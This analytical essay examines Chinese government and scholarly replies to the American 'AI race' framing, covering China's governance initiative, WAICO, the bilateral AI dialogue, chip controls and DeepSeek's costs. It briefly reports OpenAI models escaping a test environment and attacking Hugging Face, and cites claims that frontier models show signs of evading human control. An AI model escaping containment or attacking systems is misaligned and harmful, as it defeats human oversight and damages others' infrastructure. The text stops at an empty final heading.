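# How the Chinese government and Chinese scholars answer the American "AI race" framing

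## The American race framing and who answers it from China

Officials and technology executives in the United States often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race against China that one country will win and the other will lose. This framing spread in Washington after 2017 and is now the stated premise of federal policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 opens by saying that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Chinese officials reject the description. At a press briefing on 5 June 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not belong to the big powers, still less be "dominated by contest and rivalry". The quoted English is from *AI not owned by major countries* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua.

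Mao was answering a reporter's question, which is included in the Beijing News (新京报) report *全球人工智能竞赛进入“中美争霸”？外交部回应* (2026). The reporter cited Western commentary that the AI race had become a Chinese-American struggle for supremacy, then added that companies from the two countries had recently started joint projects in large models and robotics. The question invited the answer she gave. Her Chinese wording is slightly softer than the English. In Chinese, she said that AI is not the exclusive preserve of big countries, much less something that should "slide into" competition and confrontation, which sounds more like a future danger than a present condition. She then listed what China offers instead: the Global AI Governance Initiative (its 2023 statement of principles), the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, and a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched the following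 month. She did not deny that Chinese companies compete with American ones, or that China would like to lead.

### The argument and its premises

Put as an argument, the race framing runs roughly like this:

1. Leadership in AI brings lasting economic and military power.
2. The country that gets there first keeps its advantage.
3. China is trying to get there first.
4. Therefore, if the United States slows down or shares its technology, it loses.

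American officials openly link AI to power. The White House wrote in the Action Plan that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain both economically and militarily. On a trip to Ireland in September 2026, President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026).

What counts as winning the race has changed from one administration to the next. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes what influential people in Washington believed under President Biden. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most human cognitive work, to arrive soon and suddenly, and to give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage". Several of Trump's advisers don't believe this. Sriram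 Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said in September 2025 that the race covers chips, models and applications together and that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). By that measure, the United States wins when most of the world uses American technology.

The claim that the winner of a race to AGI would keep its advantage looks doubtful. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, cites an estimate by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that China was three to six months behind. Froman asks what could happen in that time to put the winner in a categorically different position. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, adds that AI capabilities spread like other software, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese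 systems that fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues that even a six-day lead matters if it lets one side find and plug the holes in its software before the other side can exploit them. His argument is reported in *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. This is a decent reason to want even a short lead, but it does not show that the lead would last, which the race argument depends on.

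A lasting lead is more plausible in market share, since customers who build on one supplier's chips and software find it costly to switch. But the stakes are also lower. Losing a large export market would hurt, but it hardly fits Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning in September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China comes out on top, reported in ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). The urgency of the rhetoric seems to come from the idea of a race to AGI, though much of the policy is aimed at market share.

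### What follows for policy

Export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, are meant to stop China from winning the race. In the Action Plan, the White House proposed using location-verification features on chips, extending the controls to components of chipmaking machines, and pressing allies to adopt similar controls, with secondary tariffs if necessary. The White House also favors light regulation because it fears that rules will slow American AI development. In the plan, it told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider limiting AI funding for states whose own AI rules might make the money less effective.

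The plan also calls for a coalition. The United States would export its whole "stack" of hardware, models, software and standards to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance", and its diplomats would counter Chinese influence in bodies such as the United Nations and the International Telecommunication Union. One result came at a summit in India in February 2026. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* reports that the United States and India signed an AI partnership there alongside the Pax Silica Declaration, an agreement on securing the supply of chips.

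These premises don't settle whether the US should sell chips to China, though. Withholding them makes sense if the goal is to reach AGI first, but selling them may make sense if the goal is market share. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to build its own.

Trump put off signing an executive order on AI in May 2026, saying he did not want "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", but signed one less than two weeks later. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The race framing also leaves room for talks with China. In November 2026 Bessent outlined a US-China dialogue with exchanges on model testing and communication about serious incidents, but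 no commitment to slow down, as reported in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). In a June speech, he had called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI and said the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead".

### How companies promoted the race

Transformer dates the American fear of losing the AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a data scandal at Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. The defence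 contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for more military spending on AI, and the Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

Companies and investors then applied the argument to regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, and linked it to requests that included faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. A political fund with a similar message, launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million.

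This history shows that many people who promoted the race stood to gain from it, and that the slogan can support opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls in order to win, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, wanted looser ones for the same reason. The history doesn't show that the premises of the race framing are false. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are true believers, and discloses that its own main funder also financed two of the research groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy.

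There are also fewer critics of the framing than there seem to be, because three of the sources rely on the same researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The article draws on a paper he co-wrote, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) both quote him for much the same point.

Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had for years invoked China in promoting the race, but by September 2026 both had called for a slower pace so that safety work could catch up. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump refused because he said the United States must keep its lead.

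### Who speaks for China, and with what weight

Xi Jinping's speeches are the most authoritative, since he leads both the party and the state and everyone below him adopts his wording. He announced the Global AI Governance Initiative himself, which helps explain why Mao and her colleagues cite it so often.

The foreign ministry states the government's current position, and its tone changes with diplomatic events. In *外交部：中美都是人工智能大国 应加强合作*, 万 and 冯 (2026) reported for Xinhua that on 9 September 2026, after American accusations that Chinese companies had copied US technology, Mao told the United States to stop making false charges and smearing China. Seventeen days later, after Xi had met Trump, a reporter asked about the American habit of saying "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The ministry replied that it respected the American wording, according to 新京报's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*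 (2026). The commerce ministry says less about principle, but its announcements bind companies. Froman describes rules from October 2025 in which it claimed jurisdiction over any product containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese heavy rare earths.

People's Daily is the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, and Qiushi is its theoretical journal. In both, a text's authority depends on who wrote it. An editorial, or a text by Xi, states the party's line. An article by a government body gives that body's view. For example, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, compared AI to the steam engine and electricity in a People's Daily article. An academic's essay in either publication shows little more than that the editors found the view acceptable.

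The popular press is often ruder than the government. In the headline of *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), the nationalist site Guancha (观察者网) accuses Bessent of spouting nonsense. The headline should not be read as policy, because the same article quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson saying that the two countries should work together on AI.

University scholars who advise the state, such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, have some influence on policy but do not speak for the government. Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, has no official mandate, but it is useful because its staff follow Chinese policy closely and explain it to foreigners. Working in China is also not enough to make someone representative of Chinese views. Abiri teaches at Peking University, but his article is mainly a contribution to an American legal debate.

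Scholars in China also write under constraint. The party supervises universities and the press, and since 2015 its disciplinary rules have punished members for "improper discussion" of the leadership's major policies. When a scholar agrees with the foreign ministry, readers learn little about the scholar's own views, because the scholar might have written the same thing without believing it. Disagreement is more informative, and so are claims that outsiders can check. *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026), an article in the party-owned tabloid Global Times, includes some expert comment that merely restates Mao's point. But in the same article the economist Liu Gang says that Chinese and American companies still cooperate on robotics, open-source software and supply chains, which outsiders can check regardless of why Liu said it.

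Even if few Chinese academics publicly call for beating the United States to AGI, some people in the government may still want to. Outsiders tend to hear frank remarks second-hand, without the speaker's name. For example, Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that at a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

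### Three replies that need different evidence

Speakers from China often give three replies to the race framing without distinguishing them. One is that the race is wrong in principle, because AI should serve everyone and states should not fight for mastery of it. Mao's June statement is an example. This is a claim about how countries should behave, so it could be right even if both countries were racing. Its weakness is inconsistency, because China itself behaves as if it has a rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders, on security grounds, to avoid travelling to the United States.

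Another reply is that the race is a cover for keeping China down. Chinese officials use the term "AI hegemony" for American use of chips, rules and sanctions to keep control of AI, and "exclusive groups" for US-led technology coalitions that leave China out. They can cite the Action Plan, in which the White House writes of "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced computing. But someone who sincerely believed in the race would adopt the same policy, so the policy doesn't establish the motive. The word "cover" also doesn't fit well, because holding China back is a declared aim of the plan.

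The remaining reply is that China isn't racing because it is pursuing a different goal. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that spreading AI through existing industries suits China's strengths better than staking everything on AGI. Transformer also points out that the AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for AI, never mentions AGI. This reply is the easiest to test. It has real support if the race is to AGI, but it is much weaker if the race is for market share, as Krishnan defines it, given the State Council's goal for 2030 and China's emphasis on open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, and they compete for the users Krishnan wants to count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that the American narrative could become self-fulfilling if it takes hold and China feels compelled to race.

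## The official answer: equal rights, no blocs and a new organisation

When Chinese diplomats answer the race framing, they usually draw on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023, one day after the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English version as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The text names no country, and much of it concerns privacy, bias, ethics and testing, where few governments would disagree. Only a few clauses answer the race framing, and most of them are in a single paragraph.

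### What the clauses are aimed at

The ministry writes that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The first two terms cover small and poor countries, while "social system" covers China itself, in reply to the American argument that a one-party state should not have the most powerful technology. It is unclear what the right would require of anyone else. If it only forbids countries from sabotaging each other's AI projects, the United States can keep refusing to sell chips. If it requires anyone with chips to sell them to everyone, export controls violate it, but hardly any government, including China's, accepts such a duty for its own strategic goods.

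China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. In 2023 the obvious targets were the G7 and the US arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The clause applies only to groups meant to obstruct others, and every group denies having that aim, so China can belong to groups such as BRICS without breaking its own rule.

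In the same paragraph, China opposes the disruption of supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The foreign ministry defines neither term, but "unilateral coercive measures" is the UN's term for sanctions that the Security Council has not approved, and here it mainly means export controls. The commerce ministry later made much the same complaint under the name "AI hegemony". The complaint about monopolies has some basis. In the overview of its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), the World Bank puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 70 to 95 percent, and the combined share of three American companies in public cloud computing at two-thirds. But the clause combines two different things, a company's lead in chip sales and a government's control over who may buy the chips.

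The call to make AI technologies public "under open-source terms" has changed meaning since 2023. In 2023 the best-known open-weight models were American, above all Meta's Llama, so China was partly asking to keep its access to them. By 2026 Chinese companies led in open models, and the same call had become a way to promote their models. It doesn't specify which technologies should be open or require any Chinese company to publish anything.

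The initiative's wording is weakest on institutions. China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about setting up an international body for AI. The UN appeals to China because every country has a seat there and Washington cannot pick the members. But supporting discussions commits China to very little, and the ministry proposes no powers or voting rules for the body. The whole initiative is also non-binding, with no signatories, no deadlines and no process for complaining that another country has broken it.

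### From Paris to Shanghai

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI to control their citizens and subsidising cheap technology for export. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) quotes the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replying with the initiative's main points. He called for open-source technology and help for developing countries, and objected to drawing ideological lines, "overstretching" national security and politicising trade. He did not answer the charge about controlling citizens in the quoted remarks. The occasion still suited him, because China was one of 61 signatories of the summit's statement on inclusive AI, along with France, Germany and India, while the United States and Britain did not sign.

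Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan. In 2023 China had talked about an institution within the UN framework, but now it was offering to host one in Shanghai. It hadn't given up on the UN, where the General Assembly had adopted China's resolution on AI capacity building by consensus.

WAICO was established a year later at the 2026 World AI Conference, where Xi gave the keynote. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" but a symphony. He asked countries to oppose placing one country's security above that of others, and warned against "new historical injustice". He clearly meant the United States, though he mentioned it only as the place where scientists first proposed the concept of AI.

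He also made pledges for the next five years:

- 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training and seminar programmes;
- AI application centres with six groupings: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the regional bodies for Southeast Asia, the Arab world, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean;
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, an AI system for weather warnings.

These are useful but small. Five thousand places come to a thousand a year for the whole developing world. Xi promised no chips, computing time or money, although poor countries are furthest behind in computing power. By the World Bank's count, low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent of the world's capacity in shared commercial data centres.

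Membership is also modest so far. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a signing ceremony for WAICO's founding agreement but doesn't give the number of signatories. In an interview with the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan, translated by Pekingnology (2026), the People's Daily interviewer said that 29 countries, most of them from the Global South, had "responded" to China's initiative, which presumably means they signed. By comparison, the UN has 193 members.

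Xi's speech added to the 2023 text a call for measures to "forestall loss of control", meaning AI systems escaping human direction. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment as safety researchers understand it. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group suggests that he raised it now because China's underlying models are close to the frontier and China needs to look credible on their safety, which officials treated as a distant problem while the models lagged. If the concern is sincere, it considerably strengthens the official answer, because a danger that also threatens the leading country gives it a stronger reason to stop racing than fairness does.

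### The letter that asked countries to choose

The clause on exclusive groups looked most justified in August 2026. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the State Department's Jacob Helberg announced in June that 35 countries had signed an American declaration on "AI opportunity". On 14 August, Michael Martina of Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the State Department had drafted a letter to those countries. The draft stated that "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warned them that they would be excluded from the US-led coalition if they also joined China's.

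The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* notes that the draft letter never mentions China, but Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side* (2026) describes the move as designed to deprive China of chips, models and critical minerals. The State Department would not comment on the draft. ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied on 19 August that China opposed taking sides and forming camps on AI, and that each country could choose partners to suit its own conditions and needs.

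Kazakhstan shows why this reply may work. It has critical minerals that the United States wants, and it belongs to both Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, and WAICO. Under the American draft it would have to leave one of them, while Lin's principle would let it stay in both. The principle also suits China, which has fewer rich allies than the United States and gains whenever a member of the American coalition hedges. The principle may still be right, but China has not yet had to uphold it against its own interests.

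### Negotiating as one of two AI powers

China rejects the race, but it has also negotiated with the United States about AI as one leading power with another. Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under President Biden. Trump and Xi agreed on a new government-level dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. People's Daily then called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation and said the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain" (Tian, 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). The commentary allowed for competition alongside cooperation, and blamed the zero-sum thinking of "some people" in the United States for chip controls and investment curbs.

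The first round of the new dialogue took place in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that it was held under the two countries' trade consultations, where officials also discussed tariffs. It was the first AI dialogue under the trade talks, but not the first between the two countries. During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

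Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, explained the position to Newsweek a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) gives his main remarks. He used the word "race" himself, saying the relationship should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser. He also said the two countries should "install guardrails and brakes" together. This is a more careful answer than saying there is no race. Two competitors can both be better off if neither cuts corners on safety, and competition is the reason they need an agreement.

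Xie's argument for openness was weaker. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to stop them. Xie took this as proof that openness does not create insecurity. The incident shows that an open model can help a defender, but it doesn't rule out attackers downloading the same model.

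There is some tension between equal rights for all countries and two of them settling safety rules in private. When a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel. But he also called talks with Washington part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", in the words of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). "Strategic stability" is a term from Cold War arms control, which was also negotiated between two powers.

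A more detailed Chinese agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. In its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, people close to the Chinese negotiators said that time had been short in September and that concrete questions would wait until November. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one. Without such definitions and deadlines, the incident channel does little more than let the two sides contact each other. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted other countries to have more of a voice.

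Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed military decisions that use AI should always involve humans, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the understanding Xi reached with Biden in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, though "involve" could mean almost anything from the power to veto a decision to a formal sign-off. However, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi asked for joint work on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026),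 in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes they left open.

It is doubtful whether the follow-up round took place. On 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin published a column by Abiri whose photo caption still said the next dialogue was due that month. By early December there seemed to be no public report of a meeting. The Shenzhen summit may have replaced it, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would "advance" the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's questions have no public answers yet.

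### The Qiushi essay and its World Bank figures

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published a much darker account of AI's dangers than Xi's phrase about loss of control. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), Qing Yuan (青原) writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that humans did not intend and might even threaten human survival.

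Qing also blames the lack of cooperation on "individual countries", which in Chinese official prose usually means the United States. Qing says their repeated export controls and club-like "small circles" outside the UN have reduced trust between the great powers, which therefore cannot make progress on military AI, open-source sharing or joint risk assessment. The claim is plausible, but the September agreement came while the export controls were still in force, so the loss of trust evidently made cooperation harder but not impossible.

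The proposed remedies don't quite match the problems Qing describes. Qing complains that AI governance is scattered over too many parallel forums, then praises WAICO, which is another one. After warning about human survival, Qing recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Small projects can build trust, but they seem an odd place to start if models are already slipping out of control.

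To show how unequal AI has become, Qing cites the World Bank: "a few developed countries" hold 87 percent of large models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. All three numbers are in World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), but there they describe high-income countries. That group has more than eighty members, so "a few" is wrong. The first number also counts "notable" models, which isn't quite the same as large ones. (In the overview of the full report, the start-up share is 85 percent.)

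More importantly, Qing does not mention that the World Bank classes China, one of the two leading AI powers, as an upper-middle-income country. The remaining 13 percent therefore includes Chinese models, along with those of India and every poorer country. The Bank treats China as a special case. Its overview describes China and India as catching up, and credits China with 66 percent of the world's patent filings on generative AI from 2014 to 2023.

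China is also about to leave that side. Its income per person was $14,230 in the 2026 update, $145 short of the high-income line, according to Our World in Data figures quoted in Human Progress' *China nearly enters the World Bank's high-income group*. The year before, it was $275 short, based on the numbers in The Daily Star's *China on track to reach high-income status in one to two years*. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) shows that no country moved into the high-income group in July 2026. Once China does, the rich countries' share of AI will jump, although nothing will have changed for Ethiopia or Cambodia. Qing could have made a stronger case against concentration by citing another World Bank figure, that the United States alone produced 62 percent of all notable models ever made.

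### Is WAICO a complement to the UN or a rival bloc?

In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as an attempt to compete with the United States over AI governance. She calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, and a way of moving the Global South onto China's "stack" of AI technology. In her view, the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on China. She thinks WAICO is more attractive than earlier Chinese attempts at such organisations, because many countries cannot afford the best American models and had no part in writing Western rules. But she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining support.

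In the interview that Pekingnology translated, Xue Lan replies that people who think WAICO might replace the UN are completely mistaken. He says the UN has legitimacy because nearly every country belongs to it, and that a government that defies it faces moral condemnation. But it lacks the means to turn decisions into action, which he says WAICO would supply. This addresses the worry about replacing the UN but not Schaefer's point, because an organisation can complement the UN and still be a counterweight to Washington.

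Xue mostly concedes the point about dependence. When the interviewer asked what China would gain, he said that Chinese companies might go to these countries to deploy AI systems and build infrastructure, and grow as a result. He added that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build the largest models, so other countries' opportunities are mostly in applying them. That view is realistic, but it reduces the equal right to develop AI to something closer to an equal right to use it.

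How much a country comes to depend on China will vary with what it takes from China. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after a country has downloaded it, and local engineers can adapt it to their own language. The interviewer had met an Ethiopian representative who valued Chinese AI because it supports Amharic, which has over 100 million users. Data centres, cloud contracts and foreign technicians are much harder to replace. So Schaefer's warning seems right about infrastructure and less convincing about models. The warning also applies to the American plan to export a complete stack to allies.

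Kazakhstan's double membership suggests that WAICO isn't an exclusive bloc so far. Judged on exclusivity, the American coalition under the draft letter comes closer than WAICO to what China condemned in its 2023 clause.

### Concentrated power, or American power?

The official texts condemn monopoly and domination in general terms, but the remedy they propose is always wider access, never a limit on how much computing power or influence one country may have. They would allow two countries to stay far ahead of the rest, provided that neither blocked the others, and Xi's objection to a solo performance does not rule this out.

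The official texts also distribute rights among states, not among people. In the 2023 initiative, China opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems", which protects governments from outsiders. The initiative includes safeguards for personal privacy, but nothing in it would stop a government from using AI to tighten its hold on its own citizens, which was Vance's charge in Paris. Xue goes further than the official texts, at least about companies. He says the wealth from AI should not go only to the firms behind it, and that society must have a say in where those firms lead.

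Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model, even though Xi praised that kind of cultural independence in Shanghai. Taiwan is building the model on its own government's data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Costigan also thinks China's claim to belong to the developing world is becoming less convincing.

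So the Chinese government appears to object to exclusion, and in practice to exclusion by the United States. The principle would still have some force if China applied it to itself, starting with the clause against "unilateral coercive measures". China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 fit that description about as well as American chip controls do.

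## Chinese arguments about chip controls, DeepSeek and copying

China was complaining about coercion before its 2023 initiative. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) call this a decisive shift because the new rules targeted the computing power behind frontier AI and not just particular firms. On 8 October Mao Ning, speaking for the foreign ministry, said that Washington was abusing export controls in breach of trade rules and damaging global supply chains, and that it could not hold back China's development. Chinese officials have repeated these points since, often while announcing a countermeasure.

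| Date | American step | Chinese reply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Alleges abuse of export controls; complains to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December |
| October 2023 | Bans the H800, a slower chip that Nvidia had made for China to comply with the 2022 rules | Accuses Washington of overstretching national security; announces export licences for graphite three days later |
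| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, more equipment and software tools | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
| April to July 2025 | Requires licences for Nvidia's H20, then lets sales resume | Summons Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 |
| January 2026 | Allows sales of the stronger H200 under conditions | Hesitates to let companies buy it |

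*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance commentary by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the American conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Sellers must give the US government a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which the researchers say raised Chinese fears of tampering. By May, Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said China "chose not to" buy them because it wanted to develop its own. The researchers blame the American conditions, but they also write that China is unlikely to build critical infrastructure on a foreign supply it considers unstable. That would be a reason to hesitate even on better terms.

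### The legal and economic complaints

WTO rules let a country take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security, and the United States holds that no panel may second-guess that judgement. China's complaint seems never to have led to a ruling. China is poorly placed to argue that the exception is narrow, since its own Export Control Law of 2020 also relies on national security. Its legal case looks better against the 2026 rule than against the original controls. Paying Washington a share of the price doesn't make a chip any less dangerous for China to have, so the revenue share makes the policy look more like a commercial bargain than a security measure.

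The complaint about supply chains doesn't depend on the law. The Fudan researchers cite figures showing that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from more than 20 percent to around 5 percent, and that Nvidia was left with about $2.5 billion of H20 chips it could not deliver. So the controls do hurt American suppliers. But the US government can accept this and still think the controls are worthwhile, and China's bans on gallium and germanium exports do the same kind of harm to chipmakers elsewhere.

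The boldest claim is that the controls fail because they push China to innovate. This seems to conflict with the complaints about harm, since a government whose industry gains from sanctions has little reason to demand their removal. Both can be true if the controls hurt now and help later, but then the claim is partly a forecast. It also needs separate evidence that the controls fail and that they spur innovation, because Chinese companies might build excellent models with stockpiled or smuggled chips, for instance, without the controls having made them more inventive.

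### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million

The favourite example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later, after which American technology shares fell sharply. In March 2025 Foreign Minister Wang Yi listed DeepSeek among China's technological achievements and said that blockades and suppression lead to breakthroughs and innovation. In June Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, also played down the chip restrictions, pointing to China's energy supply, telecoms networks and manufacturing, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Founder Says U.S. Chip Ban Won’t Hold China Back* (2025).

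Much of the excitement came from a cost figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the hours that its H800 chips spent on training:

- 2,664,000 hours of pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text);
- 119,000 hours of training the model to handle longer inputs;
- 5,000 hours of post-training, which shapes how the model answers.

That makes 2,788,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total is $5.576 million.

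The number of hours is believable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is roughly 330 trillion operations per second per chip, about a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) arrives at 2.5 million hours by a slightly different method. For comparison, Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performs no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

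But $5.6 million is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful training run, not the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $60 million at roughly $30,000 each. And the 5,000 hours of post-training don't include the work that went into the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3.

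The H800s had also been legal exports until October 2023. V3 therefore shows how much a good team could do with chips just under the limit in the first American rules. It is much weaker evidence about the stricter rules that followed. There is some evidence for the innovation claim, though. Nvidia had slowed the connections between chips to make the H800 comply, and DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of effort into letting chips calculate and communicate at the same time. The slower connections may well have influenced what they worked on.

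In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been his problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, because weaker model design and training doubled the requirement and less efficient use of data doubled it again. DeepSeek's V3 model suggests that the company closed much of this gap in know-how within months, but better engineering could not get it more chips.

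Liang was still saying this two years later. At an investor meeting in May 2026, he said that China's biggest gap with the United States was in resources. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the meeting from a leaked transcript. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that Liang meant computing power, not talent or technology. He was raising money by then, so he had a reason to stress what he lacked, but in 2024 he had said he had no plans to raise any.

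### Kimi K3 and the shortage of computing power

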